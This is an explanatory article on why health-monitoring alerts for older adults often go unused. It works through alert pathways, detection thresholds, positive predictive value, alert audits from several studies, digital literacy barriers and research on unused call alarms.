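# Why accurate health-monitoring alerts go unused by older adults, caregivers and clinicians

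## What a monitoring alert is and how it can go unused

A health-monitoring alert is a message that a monitoring system sends when its data cross a threshold, so that someone will look or act. In *A Community-in-the-Loop Approach to Smart Home Monitoring for Aging in Place* (Fritz, Nguyen-Truong and colleagues, 2026), a six-month US study, older adults answered fewer than one in ten of 4,719 alerts themselves.

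Such systems cover many conditions. Watches detect irregular heart rhythms, pendants detect falls, and hospital software estimates from a patient's records whether sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is developing. Ambient sensors, such as motion, door or bed sensors, are fixed in the home rather than worn. They pick up slower changes, such as fewer trips to the kitchen or worsening sleep. These systems appeal partly because potential caregivers are becoming scarcer. Fritz and colleagues cite a projection that the US will have three for each person aged 80 or over in 2050, down from seven in 2010. After a sensor takes a reading, several things still have to go right before a person does something useful about it.

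### The path of an alert

Suppose a woman of 82 lives alone and has a sensor under her mattress that flags restless nights. *Contactless Sleep Monitoring for Early Detection of Health Deteriorations* (Schütz, Saner and colleagues, 2021) analysed more than 6,000 nights of data from such sensors in the homes of 37 Swiss people aged 70 to 101.

The sensor is a thin film that turns changes in its thickness into electrical charge. The manufacturer's software converts this signal into a nightly count of "toss-and-turns", which is roughly the number of short intervals in which the sleeper made a larger movement, though the company does not disclose the exact definition. Of the 20 sleep measures that the Swiss team compared, this count had the strongest association with participants' own ratings of their health. But it measures only movement, so someone still has to infer an infection or heart failure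 from it.

Next, a rule or a statistical model compares the count with what is usual for her. The Swiss team looked for trends by eye in a 14-day moving average, and also tried an automatic method. If she moves at a steady average rate, the number of movements per half hour should follow a Poisson distribution, the standard pattern for independent events at a constant rate. The software estimates that rate from a week of data, works out how many half hours should contain no movements, one movement, two and so on, and adds up the mismatch:

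$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(f_o - f_e)^2}{f_e}$$

Here $f_o$ is the observed number of half hours with a given count, and $f_e$ is the expected number. A week with bursts of tossing produces a large total.

Someone then has to choose the threshold. Weekly totals above 1,000 mostly coincided with health changes or a displaced sensor, but Schütz and colleagues found an exact cutoff hard to set because there is no absolute definition of a relevant change in health. A single limit for everyone would work badly here because the nightly count averaged 58 with a standard deviation of 61. Other projects have used the person's own history. *Integrated Telehealth and Telecare for Monitoring Frail Elderly with Chronic Disease* combined fixed clinical limits with personal ones, set two standard deviations either side of the patient's mean. *Digital health system for personalised COPD long-term management*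 set the limit for patients with COPD, a chronic lung disease, at the 95th percentile of each patient's readings during a run-in period. About 5% of readings will exceed this limit even if nothing about the patient changes, which is about 18 nights a year for a nightly measurement.

Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for another. Sensitivity is the share of real events that the system flags: if the 82-year-old falls ill ten times and the sensor flags eight of the episodes, sensitivity is 80%. Specificity is the share of event-free cases in which the system correctly stays silent, so 90 quiet weeks out of 100 healthy ones make 90%. A lower threshold tends to raise the first and reduce the second. (Neither is the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that turn out to be real events, which also depends on how often she is ill.)

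The Swiss results show how loosely the word "accurate" can be applied to a sensor. The team identified 13 smaller trends in the movement counts and found a plausible explanation in the health reports for seven. All three of the largest increases, more than 200 extra movements a night, accompanied medical events, and two of those ended in hospitalisation or death. These matches are promising, but the team only searched for illnesses that could explain the trends. It did not check whether each reported illness had produced a trend, so the results can't be used to estimate how many illnesses the sensor would miss. In one healthy participant, the only visible jump came from someone repositioning the sensor.

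Once the data cross the threshold, the system sends a message. *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) lists four components of an effective warning: a signal word, the hazard, the consequences and what to do. The bed sensor's message might read: "Notice. You have moved in bed much more than usual for five nights. This can be an early sign of illness. Ring the nurse today if you feel unwell." Fritz and colleagues called their sleep-disturbance alert "Restless Night" because they wanted wording that would not imply judgement or cause fear. Readers who see only that label have to work out the consequences and what to do for themselves.

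The channel may be an email, a text message, an app or a phone call, and it operates on a schedule. In the same smart-home study, staff worked only during office hours, so an alert from Friday night went out at nine on Monday morning. Many systems also escalate unanswered alerts, passing them to the next person in a set order. In that study, alerts went first to the resident, then to a relative or friend, then to a community health worker who telephoned, and if necessary to a nurse.

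The recipient's response to a restless night is usually modest. A health worker might ask when the woman went to bed, how often she got up, and whether pain, worry or the toilet woke her. In the telecare project with personal limits, a nurse contacted the patient first, planned a visit if the alert persisted, and referred the patient to a doctor if the treatment seemed to need changing.

The last step is feedback, which designers easily forget. A reply closes the alert and can also improve the rule that triggered it. Schütz and colleagues cite an American project in which health professionals judged past alerts as useful or not, and alerts for bed restlessness had the best ratio of useful to not useful. Without replies, developers cannot learn that the woman's bad week was caused by a heatwave. *Understanding Smart Home Sensor Data for Ageing in Place* had to control for daily temperature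 before concluding that one man's sleep was deteriorating.

### Who receives alerts

Older adults, family caregivers and clinicians may all receive the same alert, but they are in very different positions to use it.

| Recipient | Can see | Can check | Can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older adult | The message, sometimes a chart of her own nights | How she feels and why she was awake | Rest, drink, take a blood pressure reading, ask for help |
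| Family caregiver | The message or an app, often from a distance | Her account by phone, the home on a visit | Call, visit, arrange an appointment |
| Clinician | The alert and, in many settings, the medical record | Diagnoses, medicines, test results, an examination | Order tests, change treatment, send her to hospital |

The woman knows that her hip kept her awake, but she cannot inspect the baseline that produced the alert. Her daughter has less information. *Gerontechnology*, a study of informal caregivers, notes that repeated trips out of bed could mean more frequent toilet use, which may call for a change in medication, or night-time wandering, which may reflect a change in cognition. Someone who does not return to bed may have fallen. Clinicians have the most authority, but it is often divided among them. AHRQ, the US federal agency for healthcare quality, describes a hospital programme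 in which a remote nurse reviews the patient's chart and a rapid response nurse follows up, but both still depend on the bedside team to decide the next steps.

These groups also want different things from the technology. *The Ways in Which Stakeholders Make Decisions About AI and Novel Technologies* (Schoenborn, 2026) reports interviews in which older adults and their care partners took "usability" to mean that the technology was simple enough for someone with slow fingers or poor eyesight. Clinicians cared about that too, but they also meant that it would not burden staff who were already stretched.

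### Five ways an alert goes unused

Research on warnings, much of it about product labels and natural disasters, treats a response as the last in a series of steps. The model that Wogalter and colleagues describe runs from source and channel through attention, comprehension, beliefs and motivation to behaviour. Conzola and Wogalter (2001) write in *A Communication–Human Information Processing (C–HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace* that the process can stop at any of the recipient's stages, from attention onward. For a monitoring alert, it helps to distinguish five failures.

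An alert may never reach the person it is meant for. In the Swiss homes, 22% of nights are missing from the data, mainly because of connection problems. The loss was 13% in one group of participants and 39% in the other, a difference the researchers attribute to different hotspot equipment and different technicians. A restless night cannot trigger an alert if its data are missing. Alerts also go out on channels that the intended person does not use. *The Protective Action Decision Model* (Lindell and Perry, 2012) describes the case of Saragosa, Texas, where tornado warnings on an English-language radio station missed residents who listened to Spanish-language stations.

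An alert may arrive and stay unopened. Whether it is opened depends partly on digital health literacy, the ability to find, operate and judge health information and services on digital devices. The 82-year-old needs it to find the text message, open the link and judge that the link is not a fraud. *Empowering Older Adults Through Values-Informed Solutions for Technology Adoption* notes that such tasks rest on general skills like navigating a device and managing privacy. Kaboth, Harst and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Instruments Do We Need?*, trace the concept to a 2006 definition and find no universally accepted one today. They also report that 20 of the 33 instruments they analysed rely only on self-report, so a high score may partly reflect confidence. Even people with these skills may miss an alert, because people notice a warning less the more often they see it.

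A recipient may open the alert and not understand it. Graph literacy is the ability to read and interpret charts, for instance seeing that the line of nightly movements has risen above its usual range. Numeracy is the ability to understand and use numbers, including percentages and risks. For example, "50% more movement than usual" could mean 60 movements instead of 40, not a 50% chance of being ill. Digital skill does not guarantee either ability. In *The effect of adding visual summaries to data visualizations on patient judgments*, people with higher graph literacy judged the blood pressure in the charts to be less well controlled, while electronic health literacy predicted how well people felt they understood the health implications. Chart reading is not a concern only for older people; *Assessment of graph literacy among German medical students* tests future doctors. The alert may also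 leave out information the recipient needs. According to *Deriving Multiple-Layer Information from a Motion-Sensing Mattress for Precision Care*, traditional care alarms do not show what kind of help a patient needs, and staff can end up ignoring many of them.

An alert can also go unused because the person receiving it does not believe it. Trust is a person's belief that the system will help in a situation where they cannot fully check it. For example, the woman with the bed sensor was asleep and could not count her own movements. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See) classifies trust more exactly as an attitude and distinguishes it from reliance, which is a behaviour. One participant in the smart-home study ignored alerts after concluding that the system had misread their movements. Whether that was a mistake depends on the sensor. Disbelief would be correct if somebody had moved it while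 changing the sheets.

Finally, people may believe an alert and do nothing. Lee and See report that operators may not use automation they trust because they lack time or because the effort outweighs the benefit. The daughter may be halfway through a shift, or the nurse may have no authority to order a urine test. Some inaction is appropriate, though. In the smart-home study, 93% of alerts required no action, and a person who reads an alert, thinks about it and decides that all is well has used it.

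People do not always go through the steps in this list in order. Lindell and Perry say that few people follow every step of their model in sequence, and that a very credible source may get immediate compliance without any explanation. The daughter might ring her mother as soon as she sees the word "alert", without understanding the rest of the message. A failure at one step can also show up at another. After six false alarms, the daughter may stop opening the messages because she no longer believes them. Her failure to open the seventh will look like a problem of attention, but larger print would not help because the cause is disbelief.

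### What counts as use

Researchers mostly judge these systems by usage logs, surveys of liking or health outcomes, and the three can point in different directions.

A log records whether someone opened or answered a message, but not whether they understood it. It also misses responses made outside the messaging system, such as when a daughter reads the preview on her locked screen and phones straight away. Low figures in a log are therefore good evidence that people are not using the reply function, but weaker evidence that they are ignoring the alerts.

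Survey ratings may reflect people's opinion of the whole service, not just its alerts. Participants in the smart-home study rated their likelihood of recommending it at 8.68 out of 10 on average, despite answering so few alerts. Fifteen of the 48 gave no rating, which may have raised the average, but the more interesting explanation is that people liked having a nurse or health worker to talk to. Asking people whether they would act on an alert only partly solves this problem. Wogalter and colleagues would prefer to test every warning by observing compliance in real settings, but they accept stated intentions as a substitute because such studies are costly and sometimes risky. They also report that ratings of hazard, likelihood of injury and likelihood of complying correlate strongly enough to suggest a single underlying judgement, so favourable ratings on several such questions may amount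 to only one piece of evidence.

Health outcomes matter most, but they are the furthest removed from the alert. *Effects of a mobility monitoring system on the cost of care* cites a Missouri retirement community where residents with sensors and automatic health alerts stayed 1.7 years longer than residents without them. The hospital programme that AHRQ describes reported lower mortality within 30 days of an alert and fewer intensive care admissions. Trained nurses screened the alerts and followed a fixed protocol, so these results depended on both the detector and the nurses. Results could be much worse if the same detector emailed its alerts to a busy ward.

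## Why an accurate detector can send mostly unhelpful alerts

The chance that an alert is real, its positive predictive value (PPV), depends on the detector's sensitivity and specificity and on the base rate, which is how often the event occurs among the people or days monitored. Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015), in *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, give the formula:

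$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{base rate}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{base rate} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{base rate})}$$

The numerator is the share of days with a true alert, and the denominator is the share of days with any alert, true or false.

### Rare events and false alerts

Suppose a home sensor system checks each resident once a day for the start of a decline in health, and a decline begins on 1 in 200 of those days. The system detects 90% of declines (its sensitivity) and correctly sends no alert on 95% of the other days (its specificity). Over 200 days, 100 residents receive 20,000 checks. Declines begin on 100 of them, and the system detects 90. It also sends false alerts on 5% of the other 19,900 checks, which adds 995. Only 90 of the 1,085 alerts are real, so the positive predictive value (PPV) is about 8%. On average, each resident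 triggers an alert about every 18 days, and a daughter who follows her mother's alerts waits about seven months for a real one.

Raising specificity to 99% would cut the false alerts to 199 and increase the PPV to about 31%. Better sensitivity would barely help. A system that caught every decline at 95% specificity would have a PPV of only 9%, because nearly all the alerts would come from healthy days.

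The same arithmetic applies to very good medical tests. Romero-Brufau and colleagues describe an 18-year-old blood donor whose sample repeatedly reacted on an HIV test with almost perfect sensitivity and 99.5% specificity. Only about 2 in 10,000 women like her had the virus, so her chance of being infected was around 4%. Deterioration in hospital patients is more common, occurring on roughly 2 in 100 patient-days. At that rate, a score with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity has a PPV of about two thirds. If specificity falls to 96%, the PPV drops to about one third.

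Home systems often run several rules at once, which increases the chance of a false alert. The smart-home study by Fritz and colleagues used six types of alert. If six rules each had 99% specificity and erred independently, the system would send at least one false alert on about 6% of healthy days. The study's system sent about one alert per home every two days, even though the software merged some overlapping alerts and suppressed repeats of the same type within a week.

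The base rate can also make alerts more useful, when the problem is common among the people being monitored. Some people with implanted heart devices can send readings to the clinic themselves. *Patient-initiated transmissions in remote monitoring of cardiac implantable electronic devices*, a 2025 audit of such patients, reports that 94.5% of the readings that arrived without a stated reason needed no action, compared with 51.2% of those sent because of a symptom. This is probably because problems are more common among people who feel unwell.

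### What a higher threshold costs

The increase from 8% to 31% assumed a better detector. Raising the threshold on the existing one is cheaper, but it misses more declines. The number of additional misses depends on how much the scores from ill and healthy days overlap. The table uses the same example of 100 residents over 200 days and assumes that both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width.

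| Specificity | Declines caught | Declines missed | False alerts | PPV | One alert per resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95 | 5 | 1,990 | 5% | every 10 days |
| 95% | 90 | 10 | 995 | 8% | every 18 days |
| 99% | 73 | 27 | 199 | 27% | every 74 days |
| 99.9% | 43 | 57 | 20 | 69% | every 315 days |

Most of the gain in PPV remains at 99% specificity, but the system misses 27 declines instead of 10. Whether that is a good trade depends on how many extra alerts it takes to catch each extra decline. Lowering specificity from 99% to 95% catches 17 more declines and adds 796 false alerts, or about 47 per extra decline caught. Lowering it further to 90% adds about 200 false alerts for each additional decline caught.

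Romero-Brufau and colleagues similarly compare two illustrative hospital scores. One catches 85% of deteriorations and produces 16 alerts a day per 100 patients, while the other catches 70% and produces six. About two in 100 patients deteriorate each day, so the ten extra alerts find only 0.3 more deteriorations. Staff would have to make more than 30 extra checks to find each additional one.

The noisier score still looks better on the most common summary of accuracy, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (0.93 against 0.88). This area is the probability that a patient who deteriorates has a higher score than one who does not. It does not depend on the base rate, and it averages over thresholds that no ward would use. Romero-Brufau and colleagues recommend reporting sensitivity together with the PPV or the expected number of alerts. They also warn that when alerts are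 very rare, staff become unfamiliar with the response routine.

### When an alert is worth answering

An 8% chance of a real decline can still justify a response. Let $p$ be the chance that the alert is real, $B$ the benefit of responding to a real one, and $C$ the cost of checking, which the recipient pays either way. On average, responding gains $pB - C$, so it is worthwhile when

$$pB > C, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > \frac{C}{B}$$

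This is a simple case of the rule for medical treatment that Pauker and Kassirer derived in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the general form, in which clinicians should treat a patient when the probability of disease exceeds $1/(1 + B_n/H)$, where $B_n$ is the net benefit of treating someone who is ill and $H$ is the net harm of treating someone who is not. For an alert, $B_n = B - C$ and $H = C$, so the threshold becomes $C/B$.

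It is more intuitive to set the threshold by asking how many checks someone would accept to find one real case. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one high-grade prostate cancer, which implies a threshold of 10%. The 8% alert requires about 12 checks per real decline, so it merits a response from anyone who would accept that many checks to catch one decline early.

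In this invented example, an alert is worth acting on for a nurse but not for a daughter. Suppose the nurse can check by phone in ten minutes, with the medical record open, and that catching a real decline early saves 20 hours of later care and illness. Her expected benefit is 8.3% of 20 hours, or 100 minutes, so she should call. The daughter would need three hours to leave work, drive over and return. She can't order a test or change a medicine, so suppose her visit secures only half the benefit. She would spend 180 minutes for an expected gain of 50, so she would be right to stay at work even if she fully believed the system's stated accuracy.

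A five-minute call would still be worthwhile because it could change whether the daughter should drive over. If her mother sounds unwell in 80% of real declines and 10% of false alarms, then sounding unwell on the call raises the chance of a real decline from 8% to 42%. The expected benefit of the visit is then more than four hours, so the daughter should go. If her mother sounds fine, the chance drops to 2%. *From continuous signals to accountable care*, a 2026 framework for wearable monitoring, similarly treats an alert as a request for attention rather than a diagnosis. For example, an irregular-rhythm notification should usually lead to a confirmatory heart tracing before anyone changes treatment.

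The benefit in this rule is the difference responding makes. If the daughter visits every Sunday anyway, answering Friday's alert gets help to the resident at most two days sooner. The cost also changes with workload. A nurse who covers 100 of these residents would receive about five alerts a day and spend less than an hour on calls. With 500 residents, she would spend four and a half hours on calls, leaving less time for other patients. False alarms may also annoy the resident and weaken responses to later alerts.

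People can reasonably set different thresholds for the same risk. Vickers and colleagues contrast a patient with young children, who badly wants to find any lethal cancer early, with one who dislikes invasive procedures. A possible fall also justifies a lower threshold than a few missed trips to the kitchen, since someone may be lying on the floor. The rule is more useful for judging whether a response is reasonable than for predicting it because, as Djulbegovic and colleagues note, the thresholds people use in practice often differ from those the classic model calculates.

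### Correct readings, important events and new information

So far, a "real" alert has meant one that reflects a real decline, but people also call an alert accurate when the sensor has only measured something correctly. A correct reading may not indicate an important event, and even when it does, the recipient may already know about the event.

The readings themselves can also be uncertain because infrared motion sensors cannot tell who is moving. A caregiver's visit may look like activity by the resident. *Passive Smart Home Monitoring for Delirium-Relevant Anomaly Detection* notes this limitation in its own data, which came from people with dementia.

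That 2026 study also shows that detecting an unusual day is different from detecting illness. The researchers looked for signs of delirium, a sudden state of confusion, by comparing each day with the person's previous ten. Their main algorithm flagged a median of 11% of days across 13 people. A second algorithm used the same measures, but the two agreed on between 0% and 40% of the days that either one flagged, depending on the person. Nobody had recorded which days involved delirium, so the study can't show which algorithm detected it better, or whether either detected it reliably. Both may have correctly found days that were unusual by their own definitions.

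An alert about an important event may also be unhelpful because the person already knows about it. In a 2025 interview study, *Understanding the Thoughts and Preferences for Technologies Designed to Detect Feelings*, most older adults said they already knew when they were lonely. One said, "I know I'm lonely I don't need an alert". Some others thought an alert could still help by giving them concrete evidence or a push to act.

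Clinics have the same problem with long-lasting conditions. In the US program described in *Veterans health administration national cardiac device surveillance program*, staff notify the local clinic up to twice when atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, lasts more than 24 hours, and can then switch the alert off. A clinic can ask for notifications again, for instance after a procedure to restore normal rhythm, when a recurrence would be new information.

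In the rule for responding, faulty readings and harmless changes reduce the chance that an alert is real, and already knowing about the problem reduces the benefit of answering it. Recipients also differ in what they already know, so a resident may know that she has been sleeping badly when her daughter does not.

### The Swiss home-nursing study

*Acceptability Among Community Healthcare Nurses of Intelligent Wireless Sensor-system Technology* (Cohen, Kampel and Verloo, 2017) gives an unusually direct count of how many alerts nurses found useful. The data come from a pilot randomised trial in the French-speaking part of the canton of Valais between August 2014 and March 2015. Of 68 older home-care patients, 34 received sensors in addition to usual care and 34 received usual care alone. Fifty-seven patients completed the trial. The 17 participating nurses had a two-hour training session.

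The sensors recorded movement around the home, time in bed, toilet visits and fridge openings. After a two-week assessment, the system ran for three months and compared each person's behaviour with their previous two weeks. A change of more than 20% could trigger an alert, which the system sent once a day by text message, then email, then a smartphone reminder. That threshold is low for some of these measures. If a woman opens her fridge ten times a day on average, three more or three fewer openings would exceed it but may mean nothing.

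The system sent 638 alerts, about 19 per home, and the nurses reviewed 608. They classified 40 (7%) as technical errors, 337 (55%) as irrelevant to clinical assessment, 94 (15%) as needing further investigation, such as a call or visit, and 137 (23%) as directly useful. Of the reviewed alerts, 93% had no obvious technical fault, but fewer than a quarter were directly useful.

The irrelevant alerts probably involved several problems. Visitors distorted the motion-sensor data, and some residents had just fallen asleep in the living room or gone out with a friend. One nurse kept receiving mobility alerts about a woman who walked her dog every day. Another called a patient who had been going out less, but the patient already knew this and resented the question. Insurers did not reimburse the time nurses spent on such calls.

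Nurses could adjust the alert settings, but one said they could not tell how wider limits would affect detection. The system also missed two falls, probably because the sensors did not cover old houses with many small rooms. Cohen and colleagues do not report how many other events it missed, so PPV can be roughly estimated from their data, but sensitivity cannot.

The nurses judged the system more harshly overall than they judged its individual alerts. Only one of the 17 found the system helpful, and none said that the alert messages were useful for adapting patients' care. These answers and the count of 137 useful alerts can both be true. Each nurse received on average about eight useful alerts and 28 others, and an alert can tell a nurse something useful without changing the care plan.

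The nurses saw little value in monitoring patients in stable health, who rarely have the problems a detector looks for. They saw more value in monitoring people with cognitive impairment, and one gave the example of a patient with Alzheimer's disease who no longer knows to press his alarm button. Nurses are more likely to learn something new from an alert about him.

This study was small and covered only one district. The researchers wrote the questionnaire themselves, the nurses were unfamiliar with such technology, and no one independently checked the nurses' judgments of relevance. The exact percentages may not hold elsewhere, but the gap between working sensors and useful alerts is too large for a few doubtful classifications to explain.

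A later Swiss study, *Evaluation of 1-Year in-Home Monitoring Technology by Home-Dwelling Older Adults* (Pais, Buluschek and colleagues, 2020), used sensors from the same company to follow 21 patients for up to a year. A research assistant validated each report before it went to the nurses, who received only 76 and followed up on all of them with a home visit. This suggests that screening can make the nurses' workload manageable. Some of the 76 events may still have been unimportant, since a nurse may visit and find nothing wrong.

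### Alert audits from 2025 and 2026

Older home systems had similar problems. *Understanding Smart Home Sensor Data for Ageing in Place* cites an early British pilot in which 46 of 61 alerts were false. More recent audits give very different figures, partly because they count different things.

*IoT-Based Intervention and Home Support to Address Frailty-Related Vulnerability and Well-Being* (Fernández-Solana, Vélez-Santamaría and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable result, from 144 older people in rural Spain. Three other audits cover patients with specific illnesses or in telemonitoring programmes. *Alert Reduction and Telemonitoring Process Optimization for Improving Efficiency* (2025) counts the actions of a telemonitoring centre, where staff grouped each person's alerts from a single day into one action. *Implementing remote patient monitoring in lung transplant care* (2026)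 counts only the alerts that reached the medical team. *Implementing UK Oncology Nursing Society–Informed Digital Symptom Triage With Episode-Based Review* (2026) groups cancer patients' symptom alerts into clinical episodes.

| Audit | What counted as useful or actionable | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Nurse found the alert directly useful | 23% of 608 alerts |
| Fritz and colleagues | Alert required action | 7% of 4,719 alerts |
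| Fernández-Solana and colleagues | Caregiver called, visited or contacted others | about 80% of 150 alerts |
| *Alert Reduction and Telemonitoring Process Optimization* | Staff phoned or messaged the patient | 23% of 2,101 actions |
| *Implementing remote patient monitoring in lung transplant care* | Team changed the patient's care | 27% of 470 escalations |
| *Digital Symptom Triage With Episode-Based Review* | Episode needed clinical intervention | 39% of 62 episodes |

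The results of the American and Spanish home studies look furthest apart, at 7% and 80%, but the studies counted success differently. In the Spanish study, a phone call counted as a success, whatever the caregiver learned from it. In the American study, health workers and nurses made 1,060 contacts that led to only 72 interventions, and a call that found nothing wrong did not count as action. Fernández-Solana and colleagues acknowledge that their figure is only a proxy for the burden of false alerts.

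Definitions probably explain only part of the gap. The Spanish system sent about one alert per person every three months, compared with one every two days in the American homes. Spanish caregivers also generally visited every day and adjusted the thresholds to each person's habits, so they could remove the predictable false alarms.

In *Real-Time Detection of Behavioral Anomalies of Older People Using Artificial Intelligence*, Piau, Lepage and colleagues (2019) proposed a more direct measure for a French trial. After each automatic alert, a research assistant would ask the older adult, the care partner and the telecare worker whether alerting them had been relevant. The researchers planned to calculate PPV from the answers. The answers would show whether the alert gave people new information, which a medical record can't show, but they would still leave out events that triggered no alert.

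Judging alerts by health outcomes can also make useful ones look false. *Evaluation of real-world application of cardiac implantable electronic device-based multi-sensor algorithm* (2025) followed heart-failure patients whose implanted devices triggered 197 alerts in a year, or about one per patient. All 15 hospital admissions for heart failure occurred while an alert was active, which is excellent sensitivity, though based on few events. At least 182 alerts had no such admission, and counting them all as false would give a PPV of 8% at most, but some may have prompted a change in treatment that kept the patient out of hospital.

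## How alerts fail to reach older adults: devices, channels and digital literacy

Even a useful alert fails if the device does not work, or if the recipient does not use the channel or cannot open the alert. The smart-home study by Fritz and colleagues is unusually informative about all three problems because they counted who answered the alerts and by what route.

### The community smart-home study

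The 48 participants were 54 to 94 years old, and 44 of them lived alone. All 48 had at least two chronic conditions and an income at or below the US federal poverty level, which was $14,580 a year for a single person. The team recruited mainly through subsidised housing in the Pacific Northwest. Together the participants spoke seven languages, including Cantonese, Vietnamese and Russian.

Six sensors in each home recorded movement, light, temperature and humidity. Software compared each resident's recent behaviour with their usual routine, using rules that the nurses leading the study wrote with community partners. There were six types of alert: Homebody (signs of social isolation), Daytime Resting (less activity), Eating Routines (changes in kitchen use), Bathing (signs of poorer hygiene), Restless Night (disturbed sleep) and Changing Sleep Routine (a shift in sleep pattern). Alerts had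 preset thresholds, such as 48 hours without anyone using the door.

The system emailed the participant a link to a short health survey, then sent a text message if they did not reply within an hour. If the participant still did not reply, the system contacted the relative or friend they had chosen as their "support person", again by email and then text. If neither replied, a community health worker phoned the participant and recorded the answer on their behalf.

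| Step | Alerts answered | Share of all 4,719 alerts | Share of alerts still unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email to participant | 74 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Text to participant | 368 | 7.8% | 7.9% |
| Email to support person | 112 | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Text to support person | 246 | 5.2% | 5.9% |
| Health worker | 3,698 | 78.4% | 94.4% |

Fritz and colleagues give every percentage as a share of all 4,719 alerts, although fewer alerts reached each later step. The last column instead uses the number of alerts that reached each step, assuming that every unanswered alert moved on to the next. This hardly changes the figures for participants and support persons, but it raises the health workers' response rate from 78% to 94%. The true rate may be 100%, because the five counts add up to 221 less than the total and health workers gave 221 replies within an hour. Fritz and colleagues may have left those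 replies out of the health workers' count.

Health workers did not always have a conversation when they "answered" an alert. They and the nurses made only 1,060 contacts in total, so they must have closed many of the 3,698 alerts without a separate call. Most of their replies came more than five hours after the alert, which may be acceptable for a change in bathing habits but would be far too slow for a fall.

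Most of the 72 resulting interventions were modest. Health workers listened to people's worries and advised them to rest and drink enough fluids. Nurses told people to take their medicines as prescribed, or asked them to check their blood sugar or blood pressure. Nurses advised people six times to call a doctor or other provider that day, and four or five times to seek urgent care (the paper gives both four and five).

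Participants answered five times as many texts as emails, but the text always came after the email and also served as a reminder, so the difference doesn't prove that texting is the better channel. The evidence for phone calls is stronger but less precise. Staff noted that participants were much more responsive to calls than to messages, especially when the caller spoke their preferred language, but the paper doesn't report how many calls went unanswered.

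Participants also had good reasons not to reply. No action was needed for 93% of the alerts, and the office-hours schedule could make them badly out of date. If a resident last went out on Wednesday at 7 p.m., the 48-hour limit would pass on Friday at 7 p.m., an hour after the office closed, and the email would arrive at 9 a.m. on Monday. By then, four and a half days after that outing, she may well have gone out again. Ignoring the email also brought a phone call from someone she might like talking to. Some participants may have learned to wait for the call, although the study did not test this.

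Participants also frequently reported that alerts were irrelevant or that the system had missed meaningful changes. One wanted the system to stop alerting their support person because the alerts were inaccurate, saying "I don't want to alarm her!" Fritz and colleagues concluded that standard rules did not suit such varied lives, and that systems like theirs need greater technical accuracy than the team could achieve in this study. The participants' 9% response rate is therefore not a reliable measure of how older adults respond to accurate alerts.

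People who didn't answer the messages may still have liked the service, because they could enjoy the contact with nurses and health workers without ever replying. Of the 33 people who rated how likely they were to recommend the service, 22 gave a 9 or 10 out of 10.

### Sign-up forms, unknown callers and "digital distress"

Some people dropped out before they could receive an alert. The subsidised buildings offered free internet access, but residents had to enrol with a provider that asked personal and financial questions. Seven people changed their minds about the study after being asked these questions, and some feared hidden fees or identity theft. The team then supplied mobile hotspots, which ten of the final 48 participants used. Of the 63 people who consented, 15 withdrew, all but one of them before installation. The response rates exclude these 15, who may have been the least comfortable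 with the technology.

Fear of fraud also affected the phone calls. Participants often answered only numbers they knew, and several saved the research team's number so they wouldn't mistake it for a scammer's. One person left the study because calls from unknown numbers would be too stressful. People who have sensibly learned never to answer unknown numbers or open unexpected links may ignore a genuine alert out of the same habit. A monitoring service that contacts people unexpectedly and asks about their health can look very like a scam.

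Some participants who withdrew were unsure whether a person or the technology was responsible for noticing changes in their health. Others wanted communication in their own language or objected to the loss of privacy. Participants who stayed often asked whether they were using the system correctly, and some disliked the sensors' flashing lights.

Fritz and colleagues use the term "digital distress" for the stress people experience when technology feels intrusive, confusing, poorly personalised or out of step with their language and culture. The term is useful because it covers more than a lack of skill; someone may know how to open a link and still be afraid to do it. But the idea came from interviews and staff notes, and the team did not measure distress on a scale or compare it with response rates. It is unclear how many of the 4,277 unanswered alerts were ignored because of distress, and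 how many because the content was irrelevant or participants preferred the phone call.

The preference for calls may not hold everywhere. In *Colombian Stakeholder Perceptions and Recommendations Regarding Fall Detection Systems for Older Adults*, a 2023 study of 25 people, most of the older adults and caregivers wanted a fall alarm to notify the relative or caregiver by text or email alone. But many of the 25 had never used a fall detector, and their opinions don't show whether people would notice a text about a fall in time.

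### Call alarms that people did not press

Older technology had similar problems. A call alarm is a button or cord, often on a pendant or a wall, that connects someone to a call centre or to staff in the building. Fleming and Brayne (2008), in *Inability to get up after falling, subsequent time on floor*, followed 110 people over 90, mostly in Cambridge, England, for a year. Sixty-six of them fell a total of 265 times. In 143 of these falls, the person was alone and could not get up without help. They had a call alarm in 141 of those falls but did not use it in 113, or 80%.

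People did not use their alarm in 62 of 66 falls in care homes and hospitals, 28 of 36 in ordinary homes, and 23 of 39 in sheltered housing (private flats with a warden on call). The person lay on the floor for more than an hour after 38 of the 141 falls, and in 37 of these they had not used the alarm. Among the 28 falls where people did use it, only one or two involved such a long wait. In one, a care-home resident took over an hour to crawl around her bed to the call bell.

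These figures probably overstate how much pressing the button would have helped, because people who can use an alarm may also be better at getting help in other ways. Of the 20 people who spent an hour or more on the floor, 13 had severe cognitive impairment. Many people also fell more than once, so the 113 falls involved fewer than 113 people.

Fleming and Brayne recorded a wide range of reasons for not using alarms but did not report how common each was. Some people saw no need for an alarm, including one who could bang on the wall for a niece next door. One woman refused a pendant because she thought it would keep going off by mistake. She often left the kitchen and bathroom lights off in her sheltered flat in case she pulled the alarm cord instead.

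Others had a pendant but weren't wearing it. One person hung it on the back of a chair and said they didn't have to wear it yet. Another put it on the bedside table, fell while undressing for bed and could not reach it. They lay on the floor all night, until someone delivering a newspaper heard them through the doorbell intercom.

Even people wearing the alarm did not always press it. One wanted to get up without help, and another was afraid of being taken to hospital. Others wanted help, but one man's pendant failed after a power cut, and one woman was confused and thought she had already set hers off. Another woman, who fell in the street, didn't try hers because she assumed it would not work there, and a passing driver eventually helped her up.

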